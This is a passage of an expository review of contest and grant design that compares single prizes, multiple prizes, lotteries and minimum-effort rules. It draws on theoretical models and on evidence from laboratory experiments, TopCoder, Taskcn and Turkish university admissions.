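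Suppose again that a quarter of applicants can get a grant worth 1 and that effort a costs a². The funder now sees each applicant's effort multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If she funds the best performers, the result depends on σ in two ways.

When σ is small, a little extra effort greatly improves an applicant's chances, so those who enter work hard. Competition raises the threshold until entering is barely worthwhile, and many stay out. With σ = 0.3, 40% of applicants enter. Each entrant exerts effort of 0.79, and average effort across all applicants is 0.32.

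The funder can weaken the incentive by lowering the threshold so that 63% of applicants pass, then funding two in five of them by lottery. Each applicant's chance of funding is still a quarter, but extra effort now raises it by less, and everyone enters and exerts an effort of 0.5. No contest can produce a higher average effort, because the expected prize is ¼ and an effort of 0.5 costs ¼.

When σ is large, extra effort is already a weak way to improve one's chances, and lots weaken it further.

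| Noise σ | Best performers win | Lots among the 63% who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The switch comes at σ = 0.64 in this example. Above that, the funder should simply reward the best performers, and applicants keep a positive payoff.

In Valvassori Bolgè's result, the case for lotteries gets stronger as assessment gets more precise, whereas funders usually defend lotteries by saying that they cannot tell good proposals apart. The result concerns only total effort, and a funder who wants the best projects or wants to spare applicants work has different reasons to use a lottery. The noisy version also assumes that all applicants are equally able.

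### Contestants who hate losing

Some people stay out of contests because they expect to be disappointed. Ryvkin and Wu (2026), in *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion*, return to identical contestants and perfectly observed effort but assume that losses hurt more than gains please. With a common prize for everyone but the last, a contestant who expects the larger prize with probability P values the gap between the two prizes at

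P − L · P(1 − P)

times its size, where L measures the strength of loss aversion. The second term is the disappointment he expects, which is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. If L = 2, any chance below one half is worth less than nothing to him.

The designer knows only that the cost of effort is convex and not too high overall. She picks the prizes that maximize effort in the worst case, which is linear cost. Under the best prizes, everyone except the last-place contestant again gets the same prize, however strong the loss aversion.

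The last prize stays at zero as long as L is at most 1 and then rises. For three contestants and L = 2, the best prizes are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. Each contestant enters with probability 87%, and the guaranteed effort is about a third lower than without loss aversion. A larger last prize would bring in more people but leave less money to reward those who work, so Ryvkin and Wu conclude that managers should not always aim for full participation.

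### Between equal contestants and private ability

Baranski and Goel (2024) let private ability take a finite number of values, which connects the two extremes of identical contestants and a continuous range of private abilities. With one value, their model gives Fang and colleagues' result. With two, more competition can raise or lower effort, depending on how common high-ability contestants are.

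Take three contestants with a cost of a², and suppose each has ability 1 with some probability and ability ¼ otherwise. The weaker ones randomize over a low range of efforts and the able ones over a range above it. Total effort is:

| Chance that a contestant is able | One prize | Two equal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 1.49 | 1.55 |
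| 100% | 1.50 | 1.67 |

Two prizes work better than one when nearly all contestants have the same ability, but not when the field is mixed. A second prize gives weaker contestants more to win, which makes it more attractive for able contestants to act like them and so raises the rent that able contestants earn. The total rent is small if able contestants are rare, because few people collect it, and also if nearly everyone is able, because there are hardly any weaker rivals to beat. In both cases, the gain from spreading the cost of effort more evenly outweighs the extra rent. With an equal mix, the second prize raises the rent from 0.09 to 0.14 per contestant, and this increase outweighs the gain from spreading the cost.

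Private ability and luck are harder to combine because, in most models, a contestant must consider every type a rival might be, every effort that type might choose and every result that might follow. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Financial Constraints and Multivariate Incomplete Information in the Mixture Model of Contests*, avoids this by assuming a particular kind of luck. A contestant's performance is drawn from either a good distribution or a bad one, and his effort raises only the probability p that it is drawn from the good one. His effort might, for example, go into searching for a good subcontractor.

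His rivals then need to know only one thing about him, the average of p over all the types he might be. Suppose three contestants compete for a prize, good draws almost always beat bad ones, and a probability p costs p². If each rival's average probability is p̄, going from a bad draw to a good one raises a contestant's chance of winning by

⅔ − p̄/3.

A contestant of type θ therefore chooses p equal to θ/2 times this amount. With uniform types, p̄ is 0.15, and type 0.8 chooses 0.25. Any other distribution with the same average type would give the same values, so the hazard rate, which was central to Myerson's analysis, has no effect. With only two contestants, each has a best choice that does not depend on the rival's type or choice.

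This simplicity lets Kirkegaard give each contestant several private characteristics. If people who value the prize more also tend to have larger budgets, each type of contestant expects stronger rivals and spends less. Average performance still rises, because more contestants both want to compete hard and have the budget to do so. He also reverses the known result that the designer of an all-pay auction may gain by excluding a strong contestant. In his model, if the designer gains by excluding one of three contestants, it should be the weakest.

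## Where the views part and what the evidence shows

The rival answers are mostly correct under their own assumptions, so a designer needs to find out which assumptions fit her contest. Five questions matter most.

| Question | Answer | What gains |
|---|---|---|
| Do people play the predicted equilibrium? | Yes | Whatever the matching model recommends |
| | They work harder than predicted | A lottery, if the effort is wasted |
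| Do contestants differ more in ability or in luck? | Ability, which they know privately | One prize |
| | They are alike, and the designer sees effort well | Equal prizes for everyone but the last |
| | Luck, with frequent extremes | Several equal prizes |
| How fast does the cost of effort rise? | In proportion to effort | One prize |
| | Ever faster | Several prizes, if the field is large enough |
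| What is effort worth to the designer? | She uses only the best entry | One prize |
| | She uses everyone's effort | One or several prizes, depending on cost |
| | Nothing | A lottery, if the hazard rate rises with ability |
| Does she know the distribution of ability, and will she keep her word? | Both | A minimum effort |
| | Neither | A plain contest |

Laboratory experiments are best for answering the first question. The experimenter assigns each subject an ability and a cost of effort, so she can calculate the equilibrium exactly and compare it with what people do. But because she chose the cost herself, she learns nothing about how hard real work gets. Field studies cover real work, but researchers have to infer ability and cost from the results.

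### Do people play the equilibrium?

Noussair and Silver (2006), in *Behavior in all-pay auctions with incomplete information*, tested the basic model with groups of six. Each bidder knew only his own value for the prize and paid his bid whether or not he won. Revenue was significantly higher than the equilibrium predicts. It was also higher than in a similar experiment in which only the winner paid, although under payoff equivalence the two should raise the same amount. Bids moved closer to the equilibrium as subjects gained experience. According to the literature review in Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014), *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions*, the excess came from subjects with high values, who bid aggressively, while those with low values bid passively.

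Overbidding benefits a designer who wants effort, but it strengthens the case for a lottery when effort is wasted. With six contestants and uniform types, the prize is worth 6/7 to the winner on average, and total equilibrium effort is 5/7. If the contestants exceed that effort by more than 20%, they lose as a group by taking part.

These subjects bid money, so their costs were linear by construction. Müller and Schotter (2010), in *Workaholics and dropouts in optimal organizations*, tested Moldovanu and Sela's predictions about how to divide the prize, using groups of four with private abilities and both linear and convex costs. Average behavior agreed with the theory, but individual effort did not rise smoothly with ability as predicted. Many low-ability subjects exerted little or no effort, while high-ability subjects worked harder than predicted.

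Müller and Schotter also found that subjects exerted more than the equilibrium effort when cost was linear and less when it was convex. Part of the reason may be that working too much and working too little reduce expected payoff by different amounts. With linear cost, the best effort for the researcher of type 0.8 facing one rival is 0.32. Working 0.1 more than that lowers his expected payoff by 0.007, while working 0.1 less lowers it by 0.009, so he has slightly more reason to avoid working too little. With quadratic cost, the two mistakes lower his payoff equally. That could remove the tendency to overwork but would not by itself explain why people work too little.

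Müller and Schotter attribute the split between dropouts and overworkers to loss aversion. *Over-workers and Drop-Outs in Competitions* (2022) also bases a theory of contests on loss aversion. Liu and colleagues note that risk aversion could also produce overbidding by strong contestants and underbidding by weak ones. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by offering each subject simple gambles, some with losses and some without, and checking which choices predict who drops out.

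Why contestants drop out matters for the choice between one prize and several. With convex cost, a second prize is worthwhile because weak and middling contestants work harder for it. If the dropouts would give up whatever the prizes are, a second prize does little except let the strongest contestants work less. But it may bring the dropouts back if they quit because a single prize looked hopeless. Average effort under each prize scheme cannot distinguish these cases, so experimenters have to compare effort at each level of ability.

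Other experiments also find that weak contestants tend to fall behind. *Grading on a Curve, and other Effects of Group Size* (Andreoni and Brownback, 2014) compares two-bidder contests for one prize with 20-bidder contests for ten prizes. Half the bidders win in both, as with a grading curve that gives the top half an A. Low-skilled subjects put in less effort in the larger contest.

The theory predicts this. With uniform types and linear cost, a contestant of type 0.3 exerts effort of 0.045 against one rival but only 0.009 in the contest with 20, where luck in who his rivals are matters less and he can be fairly sure of finishing in the bottom half. A contestant of type 0.8 raises his effort from 0.32 to 0.50.

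One-shot models leave out how contestants respond to earlier results. Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, asked whether a firm should award a small prize in each period or one large prize for overall performance. Theory and their experiment both favored the large prize, though its advantage in the experiment was smaller than they had expected. After the first round, losers competed harder than winners when there were repeated small prizes, but falling behind intimidated them when there was a single large prize.

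### Ability, luck and the number of rivals

The programming site TopCoder lets researchers test the theory on real work. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 755 of its contests from 2005 to 2007, with 2,775 programmers, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*. In each contest, 15 to 20 people in an online room had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The top two won cash prizes averaging $110.

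The number of rivals varied for reasons unrelated to anyone's skill. TopCoder opened just enough rooms to hold at most 20 people each, so room size depended on the remainder after dividing total attendance by 20. Some people also registered but did not show up. The site then assigned contestants to rooms at random.

In Moldovanu and Sela's model with linear cost, an extra rival affects contestants differently:

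- The weakest hardly react, since they had almost no chance of winning anyway.
- Middling contestants work less. They compete against many people of similar ability, and an extra rival lowers their chance of a prize.
- The ablest work harder. They expect a large payoff from winning and can afford to spend part of it on staying ahead.

When Boudreau and colleagues compared TopCoder rooms of 17 and 19 contestants, they found that scores in the larger rooms were hardly different among the least skilled, lower among those in the middle and higher at the very top. Only about 5% of the observations were at skill levels where the effect was positive. Models with identical contestants predict that everyone works less on average when a rival joins, so these results favor the models with private ability.

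This evidence doesn't settle the question completely, because ability was not entirely private. Each contestant could see the names of the others in his room, colored by skill rating, and could look up their records. Boudreau and colleagues argue that a rating gives only a rough idea of how well a rival will do on the day, because skill varies from problem to problem. This is plausible, but contestants still knew more about their rivals than the model assumes.

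A score is also not the same as effort. Boudreau, Lakhani and colleagues point out in *Field evidence on individual behavior & performance in rank-order tournaments* that field studies often have no direct evidence of how hard people worked. Showing that TopCoder's ablest programmers worked harder, and didn't just take fewer risks, would require a record of how they used their 75 minutes.

Skill, room size and the average skill in the room together account for one third of the variation in scores. The rest reflects luck, uneven effort and problems that suited some people better than others. Even on a platform with careful skill ratings, measured ability leaves much of a single contest's outcome unexplained. Because each programmer appears about five times on average, a designer could estimate each person's typical score and study the deviations from it. If extremely good days are common,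 Drugov and Ryvkin's result for heavy-tailed luck suggests awarding several equal prizes.

Boudreau and colleagues also estimated what finishing in each place is worth. Only the first two places paid cash, but the model fitted best when it also gave value to finishing fifth or tenth. It implied that contestants would score 138 points with no prize, about half the actual average of 271. Programmers value their ratings, which employers use to find recruits. A contest with two cash prizes may therefore have many more prizes in practice, and a study that does not vary the cash prizes cannot show whether one or two would be better.

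They then simulated changes to the rules. Raising the number of people in a room from 14 to 25 with the same prizes lowers the average score by 41 points but raises the best score by 386. As expected, the larger room suits a designer who uses only the best entry but not one who uses all the work. Sorting programmers into more divisions by skill raises scores near the top of each new division and lowers them near the bottom, where contestants no longer have weaker rivals just behind them.

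The simulated numbers for top programmers are less reliable than the general pattern. Boudreau and colleagues assumed that each extra point takes effort proportional to (1 − a)², where *a* is the programmer's skill on a scale from 0 to 1. A programmer of skill 0.99 then needs 1/6,400 as much effort per point as the average programmer, whose skill is 0.20. The simulations also include room sizes outside the data, which cover only rooms of 15 to 20 people.

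### Working harder or attracting better people

Liu and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on Taskcn, a Chinese site where people post small jobs and the best submission wins the reward. In June 2009 they posted 120 translation jobs and 28 programming jobs, each with a reward of 100 or 300 yuan (about $15 or $44). For two thirds of the translations, they also posed as a user and submitted a good solution early. Graduate students who did not know the purpose of the experiment rated the submissions from 1 to 7.

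The translation jobs drew 3,671 submissions from 949 people, but only 533 of the submissions were neither machine translations nor copies. The lower reward drew three or four genuine translations per job, and the higher reward drew about three more. The higher reward also raised their average quality by a third of a point. The best translation improved by about as much, although the evidence for this is weaker. For programming jobs, the higher reward brought in more entries but did not clearly improve their quality.

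In the all-pay model, a larger prize makes each contestant work harder. But when Liu and colleagues compared submissions by the same person on Taskcn, those for 300 yuan were no better than those for 100. Average quality still rose because the higher reward attracted better translators.

The translators resemble Ghosh and Kleinberg's photographers, who decide only whether to enter, more than Moldovanu and Sela's contestants, who decide how hard to work. If entry is the main decision, several equal prizes can attract more people than a single one. However, a short translation may leave little room for extra effort, so the finding may not apply to a research project that could take a month or a year.

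*Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions* (DiPalantino and Vojnovic, 2009) models users who choose among many contests. It predicts that participation grows with the logarithm of the reward, so each doubling of the reward adds about the same number of participants. The model fitted data from Taskcn better the more experienced the users were. A designer whose contestants compete often can therefore rely on the theory more than one who runs a single public competition.

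The early submissions, which later entrants could see, were meant to act like a reserve price. They were about as good as the winning translations, with average ratings of 4.36 and 4.33. Experienced users tended to stay away. Later genuine translations were 0.6 points worse on average, and the best one was half a point worse.

The Taskcn experiment does not show that a minimum effort keeps out the best people. The early submission added a strong competitor, while an announced minimum only tells contestants what they must achieve. Theory also predicts that a minimum keeps out weak contestants, but the early submission drove away experienced translators and left the machine translations, which took no effort to submit. A proper test would announce a quality standard for a random half of the jobs and pay nobody if no entry met it, whereas Liu and colleagues paid a winner on every job.

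Effort does respond to prizes in other settings. Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019), in *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, measured effort directly, as time worked. Most people with no financial incentive stayed longer than they had to. A tournament prize raised work time and effort by more than 80%, and a piece rate had a similar effect. So people who have already started a job may well work longer for a prize, even if a larger prize does not improve the translations of people who choose their jobs online.

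### How fast the cost of effort rises

The case for several prizes depends on convex cost, but the field studies offer little evidence on whether cost is convex. Boudreau and colleagues assumed that a programmer's cost rises in proportion to his score, and the curved cost functions they tried did not fit the data better. Taken at face value, that favors a single prize. But a cost that is linear in points need not be linear in hours, and a designer who cares about hours needs to know how cost rises with hours.

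Piece rates offer a way to measure it. Suppose a designer pays a worker w for each unit of effort, and effort a costs him aᵖ. He works until w = paᵖ⁻¹, so a 1% higher rate raises his effort by e = 1/(p − 1) percent. When ability is uniformly distributed, a single prize maximizes total effort as long as the number of contestants n is at most 2p/(p − 1). In terms of e, this becomes

n ≤ 2(1 + e).

If a 10% rise in the piece rate makes people work 10% more, e is 1, and a single prize is best for up to four contestants. If they work only 5% more, the limit is three. If they work 30% more, it is eight. So when people respond less to pay, a designer should start dividing the prize at a smaller number of contestants.

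To apply the formula, the designer would pay the same people at least two different piece rates and record how long they work. Miller and colleagues' test of the tournament prize shows that such measurements are practical. She would also need a rough idea of how ability is distributed, because the formula assumes a uniform distribution and a narrower spread favors several prizes even with fewer contestants.

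### What the effort is worth

The strongest evidence for lotteries comes from university admissions. In Turkey, a national exam ranks applicants, and students with higher ranks can enter better universities. Families pay for tutoring and private schools to improve their children's scores. Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, ask what would happen if everyone below a certain rank received the same score and a lottery allocated the lowest-ranked places among them.

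Some of these students would get a better place than before and others a worse one, but all of them can gain. Under the ordinary exam, a student of ability t gets a place of value y(t). With a very large number of applicants, payoff equivalence implies that his expected payoff is the integral of y from 0 to t. Since y rises with ability, this payoff curves upward.

If everyone below ability x* goes into the lottery, nobody in it has a reason to prepare for the exam. Each gets a place of average value m, so a student of ability x has a payoff of xm, which is a straight line. Both payoffs start at zero. If the line is at least as high as the curve at x*, it is higher everywhere below. It is therefore enough to check that the ablest student in the lottery gains, and he does so if

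m ≥ the average of y(t) over evenly spaced abilities from 0 to x*.

Suppose abilities in the group run from 0 to 1 and the value of a place equals the student's percentile as a fraction. The average place is then worth ½. If F(x) = x², so that able students are common, the ablest student's payoff in the ordinary exam is 1/3, and he gains from the lottery because he no longer has to prepare hard to beat many close rivals. If F(x) = √x, so that able students are rare, his payoff in the exam is 2/3, and he loses from the lottery.

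Krishna and colleagues had no data on the cost of preparing, so they estimated it from students' choices:

1. Students may retake the exam, and they are more likely to do so when a slightly better score would get them a much better place. Their decisions to retake therefore show what each score is worth to them.
2. Before the exam, students choose between types of school and decide whether to take extra courses. These choices, together with the value of a higher score, show what preparation costs.
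3. If every student chose the score that was best for him, the distribution of scores then gives the distribution of ability.

With these estimates, a lottery among the bottom 52% of students makes everyone better off, whatever the places are worth, as long as all students rank them in the same order. Given the estimated values of the places, the largest lottery that harms nobody covers the bottom 63%. It raises the average payoff by 32%, and the students in it gain 83% on average. The average depends on the unit used to measure payoffs, but the finding that nobody loses does not.

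This is a simulation, since Turkey has not adopted the policy. The calculation includes effort costs that nobody observed and assumes that a higher score always goes with higher ability, so a student who gives up because he hates losing would look like a student of low ability. The basic model also leaves out luck in the exam, but Krishna and colleagues found that the lottery still raised students' payoffs when they simulated it in their fuller model, which includes random scores and retakes.

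A laboratory experiment with 602 subjects then tested the policy. Each subject received one of 11 ability levels, matched to the Turkish estimates, and decided how much to spend on imaginary study materials to reach the score required for a college. Total payoffs rose by 18.9% with the lottery, compared with a predicted 20%. Low-ability subjects gained more than 70%, compared with a predicted 65%.

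The subjects who should not have been affected lost 1.7% on average. The loss came from the ability level just above the cut-off, where some subjects stopped investing and took the lottery, although a guaranteed place at a better college would have paid more. Krishna and colleagues think these subjects may have liked leaving the decision to chance. Applied to Turkey, the results suggest that at most 15% of applicants would lose, and only slightly.

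The experiment fixed the score that each college required, so subjects had no rivals whose choices they had to guess. It shows that people understand and use a partial lottery, but not that a whole population of students would reach the new equilibrium.

The more important gap is that the simulation leaves out what students learn when they prepare. The 63% of applicants in the lottery stop preparing altogether, and this counts as a pure saving. Krishna and colleagues defend this assumption for cram schools, which teach test-taking and practice questions, but accept that their model fits less well in countries where high-school performance matters. They cite a study of American admissions by Aaron Bodoh-Creed and Brent Hickman, who allow effort to be productive and still conclude that most of it is wasted for most students.

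*The Race for Elite Destinations* (2026), a study of education and low fertility in South Korea, distinguishes in theory between study that makes a student more productive later in life and study that only improves his rank among applicants. A lottery for the same number of places removes every reason for the second kind but leaves the later benefits of the first. Students may still do less of the first kind than before, because it no longer helps them get in.

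Measuring this requires following students after the exam. If Turkey introduced the lottery only in some years or regions at first, researchers could compare students with and without it on how many hours they prepare and what they know two or three years later. If the students who stopped preparing know as much as the others, the effort was wasted and the lottery is clearly better. If they know less, the designer has to weigh that loss against the hours saved. When ability is uniformly distributed, a full contest is better than a full lottery if she puts a weight of more than ⅓ on effort.

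### What the designer knows

In Myerson's method, the designer and the contestants both know the distribution of ability. Laboratory experimenters can tell their subjects the distribution, but a foundation has to estimate it from past contests. It would usually follow Krishna and colleagues in assuming that contestants played the equilibrium and inferring their abilities from their results. If some contestants drop out or overwork, as in Müller and Schotter's experiment, the estimate will overstate the number of very weak and very strong contestants.

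How much an error matters depends on its direction. Suppose the foundation believes that its two researchers have types between 0 and 1 and sets the minimum effort at ¼, but the types are really uniform between 0 and s. The researchers know the true distribution.

| Highest type, s | Total effort, no minimum | Total effort, minimum ¼ | Total effort, best minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.667 | 0.799 | 0.833 |
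| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 0.417 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.181 | 0.208 |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.046 | 0.125 |

The minimum still helps when the foundation has underestimated the researchers by half or overestimated them by a factor of two. It does harm when s is below 4/9, that is, when the foundation has overestimated them by more than a factor of 2.25. A designer who is unsure of the researchers' ability should therefore set the minimum low, and if she has no idea of it, a plain contest is safer.

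A designer who wants to spare contestants effort needs different information. Whether a lottery beats a contest can depend on how far the best contestants are ahead of the rest, and the top of the distribution has the fewest observations. To set the tiers that Li and Qiu recommend when people exaggerate their signals, the designer also needs a publicly known distribution and the cost of exaggerating.

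### Whether the designer keeps her word

A minimum effort requirement works only if contestants believe the designer will withhold the prize when no one meets it. If both researchers fall short, the foundation may be tempted to award the prize to one of them anyway.

Suppose the researchers expect it to give in with probability p and draw lots between them. To keep type ½ willing to compete, the foundation has to lower the minimum, because staying idle now has some value. Expected total effort becomes

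5/12 − p/8.

This falls below the 1/3 from a plain contest once p exceeds 2/3. Announcing a minimum can still help a designer who sometimes gives in, but one who usually gives in should not announce one.

Records of past contests in which no entry met the standard would settle this by showing how often the sponsor kept the money. A designer can also make the promise to withhold the money easier to believe by committing in advance to spend an unawarded grant on something else, or by letting an outside body decide whether an entry qualifies.

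Lotteries need a similar promise that universities won't use other information to choose among the applicants. In the Turkish simulation, students in the lottery stop preparing for the exam, so their scores don't help universities choose among them. But a university might use school grades or interviews to pick the best of them. Students would then compete on those instead, which would bring back some of the effort the lottery was supposed to save.
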